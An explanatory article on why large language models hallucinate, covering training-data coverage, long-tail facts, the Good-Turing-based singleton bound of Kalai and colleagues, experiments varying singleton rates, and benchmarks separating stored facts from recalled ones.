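# Hallucination on tasks poorly covered by training data, and how the framing of a request changes the risk

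## What coverage and framing mean, and how they combine into a risk

Large language models, which run ChatGPT and similar assistants, are programs that have learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. They answer most everyday questions correctly, but sometimes they produce a fluent, specific statement that is false, or that refers to something that does not exist, and present it as fact. Researchers call this a hallucination. How often it happens depends on what a user asks about and how they ask.

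Suppose a user asks a model for three founding dates: those of Harvard University, a beekeepers' society in a small town, and the Marlowe Guild of Tidal Clockmakers. Harvard's date, 1636, appears in thousands of documents, and a current model will almost certainly give it. The beekeepers' date may appear only in a single scanned newsletter. The guild is made up, so no year is correct. If the model has no good information, the best reply to either of the last two questions is an abstention, a response that declines to answer or admits that the model does not know. But the model may give a year instead, and a made-up year for the beekeepers' society would look no different from the real one for Harvard.

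Definitions of hallucination differ on borderline cases. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, include text that is "unsupported by external evidence", which would include a lucky guess as well as a wrong one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post about a research paper of the same name, covers only plausible statements that are false. This narrower sense is easier to measure, because a grader needs only the true answer. It still includes both contradicting a real fact, as a wrong year for the beekeepers does, and fabricating one, as any year for the guild does.

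### How a model learns, and why most facts are rare

Developers first train a model to predict text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding the responses that human raters or automatic checks prefer.

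The prediction stage does not check whether a sentence is true. As Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, it treats all training text equally, so a fact's influence depends on how often it is repeated. A fact that appears once makes one small adjustment to the parameters, compared with ten thousand adjustments for a fact that appears ten thousand times.

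Most facts are much closer to the second case. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe web text as roughly following Zipf's law, a pattern in which a few items get most of the mentions. In its textbook form, the item at rank *n* gets 1/*n* as many mentions as the top item. If the top fact out of a million had a million mentions, the thousandth would have a thousand and the last would have one. The top thousand facts would get about half of all mentions, and nine facts in ten would have ten mentions or fewer. Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed, and the many rarely mentioned items are its long tail. A plausible reason for the pattern is that people draw on earlier writing when they write. News stories, rankings and alumni biographies all repeat facts about Harvard, while hardly anyone writes about the beekeepers except the beekeepers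 themselves.

Coverage is how often, and in how many forms, a fact or a kind of task appears in a model's training data. Badhe and colleagues sort thin coverage by language, culture, specialist field and time. Even important or famous things can be poorly covered. A holiday that a whole country celebrates can have thin coverage if little of the training text comes from that country, and an event after the data collection ended has none.

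### Estimating coverage

The most direct way to measure coverage is to count relevant training documents, which requires a corpus that anyone can inspect. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are noisy. When the team read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% had enough information to answer the question, another 27% had something relevant, and 40% were no use.

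Counting mentions of the subject alone is a poor way to measure coverage of rare facts, where the measure matters most. Among questions with fewer than five documents mentioning both the subject and the answer, Kandpal and colleagues found that mentions of either one alone no longer tracked whether models answered correctly. Coverage should therefore be judged more by the fact than by the name. Harvard is covered very well, but the fact of who ran its dining hall in 1911 probably is not. The same team also found that joint counts ranked questions in much the same order in five corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 means identical order, 0 means no relation). A count in an open corpus is therefore a reasonable guess at coverage in a similar corpus that a company keeps secret.

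Many studies use the number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page as a stand-in for how often the subject appears in training data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) does this because counting over a large corpus takes enormous computation or gives noisy results, and because the makers of models such as GPT-3 had not released their data. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) still uses page visits, and treats facts from the least-visited 20% of its Wikipedia pages as rare.

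In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested how well page views stand in for mentions in training data. They could do this because the OLMo models come with their complete training corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products and compared the counts with page views. The rank correlation averaged about 0.76 across the five kinds, but fell to about 0.10 among the 200 least-mentioned entities of each kind.

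Both numbers need careful interpretation. The sample includes only the most and least mentioned entities of each kind, so any measure that separates famous entities from obscure ones will do well on it. Correlations also shrink within a narrow range, and the correlation was only 0.41 among the 200 most-mentioned entities. Even so, 0.10 is close to zero. Page views can distinguish Harvard from the beekeepers but barely help determine which of two obscure societies appears more often in a model's training data.

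Other checks on page views give mixed results. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that each of 22 models gives to an entity's name. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) finds a correlation of only about 0.35 between page views and how often a name occurs in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. That sample has about 100 million tokens, far fewer than a training corpus has, which may explain part of the gap. Page views also don't exist for entities without a Wikipedia page. In *WildHallucinations* (2024), a test set of 7,917 entities from real-world queries, 52% had no Wikipedia page among their sources.

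For a subject like the tidal clockmakers, the only evidence of poor coverage is that the name doesn't appear in the data. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 plausible names out of pieces of real ones, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike" and "Octave of Florian". They kept a name only if an exact search in four capitalization patterns found no match in an open corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. This shows that a name is undocumented, but not that nothing has that name. A later web search suggested that 4.6% of the names they checked did exist, and 6.9% had a close variant in the corpus, though removing these did not change the findings. The method also can't distinguish an invented beekeepers' society from a real one that nobody has written about online, but the two are the same to the model because it has seen neither.

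### Arbitrary facts and derivable tasks

Thin coverage hurts some kinds of request more than others. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls these arbitrary facts and defines them mathematically as questions whose correct answers are each picked at random from a set of possible ones, independently of every other question. Under this definition, learning a thousand birthdays doesn't help a model predict the next one, which has 364 possible wrong dates. In May 2025, Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, to give his birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

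Arbitrary facts pose little risk if they appear often enough in the training data. Einstein's birthday follows no pattern, but it appears in many places, while a stranger's may appear only once, in an obituary. Likewise, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get a country's capital wrong. The risk comes from arbitrary facts that appear rarely. For base models, the theory gives an expected minimum hallucination rate, which is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data.

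A derivable task, such as a calculation or a proof, is one whose answer a model can work out or check from other knowledge. In an example from the 2025 paper, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate text before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. A model can use this method on a word it has never been asked about, so for derivable tasks it matters mostly whether the training data covers the method and the facts it requires.

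Many requests fall between these extremes. For example, a society named after a railway line is unlikely to be older than the railway, which rules out most founding years but doesn't identify the right one. Calderon and colleagues have a category for facts that a model seems not to have stored but still gives correctly after some intermediate text, perhaps by combining other facts or by educated guessing. They reasonably regard such answers as less reliable, since the same guessing produces errors when there are too few clues.

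### Two ways that framing acts

The framing of a request is its wording, its assumptions, and the form of answer it requires. Framing can change the risk in two ways, and experiments that don't separate them are hard to interpret.

One way framing can change the risk is by changing which items the user wants. "Recommend some papers on memory" lets a model name the classics, which thousands of later papers cite. "Recommend some papers on memory from the past year" asks for items that few documents mention, or that appeared after the training data ended. This small change in wording moves the request into the long tail. A higher hallucination rate on the second version would not show that the phrase itself misleads the model. More polite phrasing would not remove the difficulty either, because the user would still want recent papers.

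The other is to change how readily a model answers about the same item. "Does the Marlowe Guild of Tidal Clockmakers exist?" can be answered with a no, but "When was the Marlowe Guild of Tidal Clockmakers established?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that the guild exists. The training data contain nothing about the guild in either case. In PhantomBench, models generally invented more when the question presupposed that the item existed. A request is leading if it takes the existence of an answer for granted or steers the model toward a specific one, and neutral if it allows the model to say that there is none.

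### The risk as a weighted sum

Coverage and framing come together in a simple formula. Sort all the requests that a model receives into types. Let *q* be the share of requests that belong to a type, and *h* the hallucination rate on that type. The overall risk is then

R = Σ *q* × *h*,

summed over all the types. This is a coarser version of a standard definition. Kalai and colleagues (2025) write a model's error rate as a sum over individual prompts, each weighted by how often it occurs, and grouping similar prompts together gives the formula above. R is the chance that a request picked at random gets a hallucination, so it describes a model together with the people who use it.

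In real conversations, *h* can vary widely by task. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 question-and-answer pairs from 400 real dialogues with 25 models. Overall, 31.4% of the pairs contained a hallucination, but the figure reached 60% both for mathematics and number problems and for questions about dates and calendars. Many of these tasks are derivable, so derivability evidently doesn't prevent hallucination. The rate also depends on the denominator. In the same data, 40.8% of dialogues contained a hallucination. Similarly, if a model abstains on 40 questions out of 100 and hallucinates on 30, its rate is 30% of all questions but 50% of those it answered. For R, the denominator has to be all requests.

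The rates in the table are invented, to show the arithmetic. Half of all requests are leading, whatever their coverage.

| Request type | *h* (invented) | *q* if 10% are thinly covered | *q* × *h* | *q* if 50% are thinly covered | *q* × *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered, neutral | 2% | 45% | 0.90% | 25% | 0.50% |
| Well covered, leading | 5% | 45% | 2.25% | 25% | 1.25% |
| Thinly covered, neutral | 15% | 5% | 0.75% | 25% | 3.75% |
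| Thinly covered, leading | 45% | 5% | 2.25% | 25% | 11.25% |
| **R** | | | **6.15%** | | **16.75%** |

The model and every value of *h* are the same in both cases, but the risk is 2.7 times as high for the second group of users because they use the model differently. A company that tested the model on the first group's questions and then sold it to the second group would find it far less reliable than promised.

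With these numbers, a leading question also adds more risk where coverage is thin (30 percentage points) than where it is good (3 points). R therefore depends on which requests are leading. If half of the requests are still thinly covered and half are still leading, R rises from 16.75% to 23.5% when the leading requests are exactly the thinly covered ones, and falls to 10% when they are exactly the well covered ones.

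## Why facts seen once or never lead to wrong guesses

The values of *h* in the table above are invented. For arbitrary facts in a base model, the real value is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. This minimum is mathematically proven and applies even if every sentence in that data is true.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved the original version. One of its examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that predicts text well should offer "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write sentences like this. But if the same program writes such sentences by itself, filling in plausible names, places and days, nearly all of them will be false. The same applies to a base model, because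 people use its predictions to generate text.

Calibration causes the trouble. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to the pieces of information in a text. If a model is calibrated, the statements it generates with a probability of about one in a million each make up, on average, about one in a million of the statements that people write. Calibration on single tokens would not be enough for their argument. Trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are calibrated token by token but mostly produce gibberish.

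Suppose a model has learned from a large collection of birthday notices. Some new notices will concern people who are not in the collection, so a calibrated model has to reserve some probability for such notices. It has no information about which dates are right, so it spreads this probability over many plausible combinations of names and dates, almost all of them false. The model could avoid these errors by only repeating notices from its training data, but it would then give those notices more probability than they have in real text and would no longer be calibrated.

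### Estimating what the data leave out

The minimum therefore depends on how much real text concerns facts missing from the training data. Nobody can count these facts directly, but statisticians can estimate their share from the facts that appear exactly once, using a method called the Good-Turing estimate. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people whom the collection mentions exactly once. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 999 mentions the same person. If all the statements are independent draws from the same source, a new statement relates to the 1,000 in nearly the same way as the removed one relates to the other 999, so there is also about a 20% chance that it is about someone the collection never mentions.

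In symbols, let *p*(*x*) be the chance that a random statement concerns person *x*, and let *N* be the number of statements. Then

expected share of statements about people mentioned once = Σ *p*(*x*) × (1 − *p*(*x*))^(*N*−1)

expected chance that the next statement concerns someone new = Σ *p*(*x*) × (1 − *p*(*x*))^*N*

The only difference is an extra factor of 1 − *p*(*x*), which is almost 1 for a rarely mentioned person. The two sums never differ by more than 1/*N*. The estimate from a particular sample can still be off by chance. At 95% confidence, the error limits that Kalai and colleagues use are about 16 percentage points either way for 1,000 statements and less than 0.2 points for 10 million.

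The 200 people mentioned once serve only to estimate how much the training data leaves out. In principle, a model can memorize their birthdays, although real models often fail to produce facts they have seen. The unavoidable errors are about people who don't appear in the data at all.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

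Here *n* is the number of training documents, and the singleton rate, which they call the monofact estimate, is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. They also assume that all the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. The third term compares the number of true statements with the number of similar false ones. It is tiny for sentences like the one about the tuna sandwich, which have a huge number of false variants. But for birthdays, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, which is large enough that the bound guarantees nothing when the singleton rate is 20%.

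### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues removed this weakness in a September 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in revised form in April 2026. They compared generating text with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones will make mistakes when it generates text.

To make this exact, sort all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Then set up a test in which half of the items are real statements from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. The base model itself can take the test. Count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and as rejected otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

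error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the probability that they have in real text.

One of the two ways to fail the test is to accept a false statement. The model generates any false statement it accepts with a probability above 1/|*E*|, but that statement appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|*E*|). Each such statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the classification error rate.

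Suppose instead that the model rejects some true statements. Real text then places some probability on statements that the model rates as unlikely, and a calibrated model places the same total probability on those statements, give or take δ. True statements account for very little of this total, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|. The rest goes to false statements. The factor of 2 appears again because real statements are only half of the test.

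The minimum error rate given by the inequality can be very close to a model's actual error rate, as an extreme case shows. Suppose a model has no information about the birthdays of 100 people whom writers mention equally often. It gives each of the 36,500 combinations of a person and a date a probability of 1/36,500. Of these combinations, 100 are true and 36,400 are errors. The probability is just under the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model rejects every combination, including the true ones that make up half the test. Its classification error is 50%, and δ is zero. The minimum error rate for generation is therefore 2 × 50% − 100/36,400, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

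### The singleton bound

The remaining step connects classification to facts missing from the training data. Here Kalai and colleagues include prompts. The training data pair questions about arbitrary facts, whose answers are random, with responses. "I don't know" also counts as a valid response.

If the training data never give a person's birthday, nothing in the trained model can depend on it, so the proof can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. Suppose the model accepts 65 of the 365 dates for this person and rejects 300. The chance that it wrongly rejects the true date is 300/365, and on average it wrongly accepts 65/365 of the false ones. These two error rates add up to 1 however the model divides the dates. Since half of the test items are true and half are false, the model is wrong half of the time. Doubling this, as in the inequality above, gives a generation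 error at least as large as the whole share of probability on birthdays that the data never give. The singleton rate estimates that share.

With the correction terms, the result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The singleton rate is sr, and min|*E*c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 above it counts the valid responses to each question, the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with *N*, the number of training examples, allows for bad luck in the sample. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, the terms come to:

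| Training examples | Wrong-answer term | Sampling term | Guaranteed minimum, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 0.5 points | 242 points | none |
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 0.5 points | 4.2 points | 15.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

For the collection of 1,000 statements, the 20% is an estimate and isn't guaranteed. The guaranteed minimum rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples.

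The bound can't be raised by much, because a calibrated learner can have an error rate close to it. Kalai and colleagues describe one that memorizes every answer in its data and guesses evenly among the possible answers to other questions. With a singleton rate of 20%, it gets about 19.95% of birthdays wrong, apart from sampling error.

### The conditions on prompts, calibration and abstention

The singleton bound assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contain. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails. For example, a genealogist who asks mainly about obscure people will ask about missing facts far more often than the singleton rate suggests. Some prompts cannot be completed truthfully, such as Kalai and Vempala's example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". The theorem also assumes that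 each fact is written in only one way and that the training data contain no errors. Real data violate both assumptions, which should also raise the error rate.

Base models should be calibrated because training tends to remove errors that a simple adjustment would fix. Suppose a model gives its likely statements too little probability in total. Scaling them all up by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training should already have made that change. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which the prediction error changes as this factor moves away from 1. It should therefore be close to zero once training has settled, provided that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. Consistent with this, OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, and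 less so afterwards. But Kalai and Vempala point out that choosing among four options differs from generating free text.

A model can escape the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program made of a calculator and a question-and-answer database. It answers questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8 and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. But it is badly calibrated, because real text contains many answers it never gives. A model that gives the birthday of everyone in its data and abstains on everyone else is badly calibrated for the same reason. If 20% of the probability lies on missing people, its δ is about 20%, which cancels the singleton rate in the bound.

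Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem by itself. A calibrated base model abstains as often as the texts it imitates, and people who write about someone's birthday usually know the date. The model needs to abstain when it lacks the answer, but the people who wrote its training data couldn't know when that would be.

Post-training can teach this, but it makes the model a worse imitation of ordinary text. The theorem therefore sets no minimum rate of wrong guesses for the assistants people use. It explains why developers start from a model that guesses, and why cleaning up the training data would not stop the guessing. Post-training has removed only part of the guessing, largely because common tests reward guessing more than abstaining.

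The bound also doesn't explain every hallucination. When every fact appears many times in the training data, as the capitals of countries do, the singleton rate is zero, and so is the minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala argued that publications should also appear many times, since authors list them on web pages and CVs and several indexes copy them. They concluded that invented references were not statistically inevitable. Yet models invented references often enough to become notorious for it.

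Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault there may lie in the model, since a neural network stores a list of titles less reliably than a database does. The inequality for classification covers this case too, because a model of the wrong kind classifies poorly however much data it has. For example, a trigram model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". It predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both cases, so it will be wrong at least half of the time.

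### Changing the singleton rate on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by building training sets with different singleton rates. They copied each fact a random number of times, drawn from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, and then sampled the training data from the enlarged collection. By adjusting the distribution's shape, they produced training sets ranging from ones where most facts appeared many times to ones where nearly every fact appeared once.

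Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list from the film database IMDb, with an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 lists and generated 10,000 new ones, and a generated list counted as a hallucination if it was not in the set of true lists. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

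The bound permits a slope of one half because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. But the straight line is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. A bigram model picks the year from the genre alone, so it easily gives a film the wrong year. A training set with few singletons probably also has fewer different films, which leaves less to mix up. Models that used more of the preceding text did hallucinate less, although Miao and Kearns report that the overall relationship stayed the same. They used the bound as a guide and did not check it as an inequality, since the exact coefficients varied between kinds of model.

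Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned (trained further) four small language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. They measured the hallucination rate, which was the share of false statements among those a model generated freely, and inaccuracy, which was the share of wrong completions when they gave the model a beginning such as "[Name]'s birthday is". Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and made fewer errors of both kinds.

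In the more surprising experiment, Miao and Kearns kept the singleton rate the same and made calibration worse, because the bound allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less. They repeated some of the training examples to make the model overconfident about them. In bigram models, counting about 6% of the examples one extra time halved hallucination in some cases. Repeating the entire training set had no effect because it left the proportions unchanged.

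For the smaller T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, and miscalibration rose and stayed high. Inaccuracy settled at about its level before the change, while in ordinary training it kept falling slowly, so the repetition left the model less accurate than it would otherwise have been.

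The best time to repeat facts differed between the two model families. The T5 models hallucinated less when the repetition came late and showed no benefit when it came early. The GPT-2 models improved by 8–10% with early repetition and got worse with late repetition. Repeating facts both early and late helped neither family. Most current assistants have the same basic design as GPT-2, so its smaller improvement is the better guide to what their developers might expect, although the GPT-2 models tested were tiny by today's standards.

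Repetition may help less when a model has to answer a specific question. Miao and Kearns think it works by shifting probability toward facts the model has learned well, so that the model states uncertain ones less often. A model that generates freely can lower its hallucination rate by writing about better-known facts, but an assistant asked about the beekeepers' society can't write about Harvard instead. The test with prompted completions is closer to what an assistant does, and it showed no comparable gain. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

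Copying documents doesn't add missing facts. Including every document twice would reduce the singleton rate to zero, but just as many people's birthdays would be missing. The Good-Turing estimate would stop working because it relies on independent statements, and a copy is not independent of its original. Developers need new documents to lower the true share of missing facts.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

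Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable, relying instead on computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do. Their argument applies to every language model, whatever its design or training data.

In a simple version of the argument, every language model is a computer program that turns an input text into an output text. We can number all possible programs and all possible inputs. Suppose that for input 1, every output counts as true except the one program 1 gives, that for input 2, every output counts as true except the ones programs 1 and 2 give, and so on. Every input still has true outputs, because each rule excludes only finitely many texts. Under this definition, program 5,000 is wrong on input 5,000 and every later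 input, and the same holds for any other number. Every language model therefore hallucinates on infinitely many inputs.

The proof is sound, but it uses an artificial "truth" constructed so that every program fails, and it has no bearing on whether a model can learn birthdays or capitals. It also depends on counting abstention as an error, because otherwise a program that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

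Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version of it. But they object that an infinite set of inputs can have a very small probability. For example, a model that is wrong on every question longer than a million pages and right on all others hallucinates on infinitely many inputs, but no user will ever notice. They prove that, with a suitable training method and enough good data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes. The developer must know something about how long users' inputs tend to be, because only a limit on length makes the number of possible inputs finite. They conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not computability.

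This answers the argument from computability, but "enough good data" may be far more than anyone can collect. Suzuki and colleagues' theorem is very general because it assumes no patterns in language or in the truth. Without patterns, though, a model can reliably answer a question only if its training data contain the answer. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible texts of just 20 letters and spaces. Users will never type most of them, so the important quantity is the probability that a user asks a question the data don't cover, which the Good-Turing estimate measures.

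The two lines of theory are therefore compatible. Kalai and Vempala draw the training data from the same distribution that the model imitates. Their bound comes from limited data, and it shrinks as the data grow and fewer facts are missing. Suzuki and colleagues mistakenly write that this earlier result concerns cases where the training data and the real world have different distributions.

When the data has a long tail of rarely mentioned entities, the singleton rate may fall slowly as the data grows. Kalai and Vempala note that in heavy-tailed collections, a constant fraction of the entities often appears exactly once, however large the collection becomes. The singleton rate can still fall because it is the number of these entities divided by the number of all statements, many of which are about entities already mentioned. For example, if the number of different people grows with the square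 root of the number of statements, a hundred times as much data cuts the singleton rate to a tenth.

An assistant does not need that much data to avoid hallucinating. According to OpenAI's summary of the research by Kalai and colleagues, a model can abstain instead of guessing, though no model will ever answer every question correctly because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

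## Facts that are stored but not recalled

The singleton bound covers facts that a model never saw in training. Models also get facts wrong that appear in their training data, sometimes many times. Newer tests suggest that the largest models have often stored these facts but fail to produce them when asked. Researchers had at first taken such errors to mean that the model had not learned the fact.

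### The early frequency studies

Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered trivia questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand.

The team ran two checks on whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. The team also trained a smaller model twice, once on a full corpus and once after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did clearly worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on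 questions that had only a few, because both models did badly on those.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* found a similar pattern using page views. On the 4,000 questions about its least-viewed subjects, a model with 20 billion parameters was right 16% of the time, and a version of GPT-3 with about 175 billion was right only 19% of the time. Some of these correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's name can suggest their country, and "red" is a reasonable guess for the colour of many things.

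Both studies treated the errors as gaps in what the models had memorized. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need about one quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times BLOOM's size, to do well on rare facts. But a wrong answer to a single question can't show whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it but didn't recall it in response to that question.

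### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues designed a test that distinguishes whether a model has encoded a fact, meaning that the fact is stored in its parameters, from whether it can recall the fact when asked. They took facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions about them and check the questions by web search. The resulting benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without it, where thinking is intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the responses, about 4.5 million in total.

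One of the facts is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether each model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the start of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. The model had to either continue the text or answer a question about the bassist that replaced the unfinished sentence. Both tasks resemble what the model did in training, so they give it the best chance of producing the name.

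To test knowledge, the researchers removed the passage and asked four questions. Two ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article's and one in everyday language ("the three guys from Friends Again"). The other two reverse this, asking which band Paterson formed with the three. The last four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each question gets a grade *g*, the number of correct responses divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. The definitions are then

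encoded: *g* > 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks

known: *g* > 0.5 on all four knowledge questions

Models always took the encoding tasks without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out a fact it had never stored. Combining the two tests gives five profiles. In the table, "completes the passage" means passing at least one encoding task, and the figures are percentages of all facts.

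| Profile | What the model does with the Love and Money fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Completes the passage but needs thinking to answer all four | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Completes the passage but misses at least one question even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
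| Inference without encoding | Can't complete the passage but answers all four with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | Can't complete the passage and misses at least one question even with thinking | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the leading models at the time, had stored 98% and 95% of the facts. But they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts without thinking, and 11% and 12% with thinking. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 87% of the facts it still got wrong with thinking.

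The Gemma 3 models come from one family, so comparing them gives an idea of the effect of size. Going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Recall failures became more common because the larger model had stored many more facts that it could fail to recall. The smallest model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the largest about 47%. These figures support a milder conclusion than the one Calderon and colleagues draw from them, which is that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily get better at recalling what it has stored.

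The results for the small models also suggest that the early researchers may have been largely right about the models of their time. Gemma 3 4B had not stored more than half of the facts, even though it is much newer than BLOOM.

### Why rare facts are harder to recall

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited fifth of their pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

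Out of every 1,000 rare facts, the model recalled about 598 directly, had stored but could not directly recall about 347, and had not stored about 55. It had the answer in its parameters in about 86% of its failures on rare facts. The gap was much larger in recall than in encoding for ten of the thirteen models, all except the three smallest Gemma models.

Calderon and colleagues think that whether a model recalls a fact depends on how closely the question resembles the training text that contained it. This would explain why models have trouble recalling rare facts. A widely repeated fact appears in many wordings and contexts, so almost any question will resemble one of them, while a rare fact may have appeared in only one or two.

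A model can also store a correct answer but give it such a low probability that the answer never appears when the model always picks the most likely token (*Beyond Reasoning*, 2026). Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities doesn't fully solve this. Badhe and colleagues point out that common methods discard the least likely tokens to keep the text coherent, and may discard the correct answer with them.

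In *Beyond Reasoning*, a model rewarded for its own rare correct answers learned to give them reliably. This is good evidence that the facts were already stored in the model, because the training supplied no new ones. The method only works on questions the model already answers correctly at least occasionally, since otherwise there is no correct answer to reward.

### Asking in the other direction

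Rewording a question made no measurable difference in WikiProfile. None of the 104 comparisons between wording close to the article's and everyday wording was significant after correction for the number of tests. Both wordings were neutral and every question had a true answer, so the result doesn't show what happens when a question assumes something false.

GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article, but 74% when it ran in reverse.

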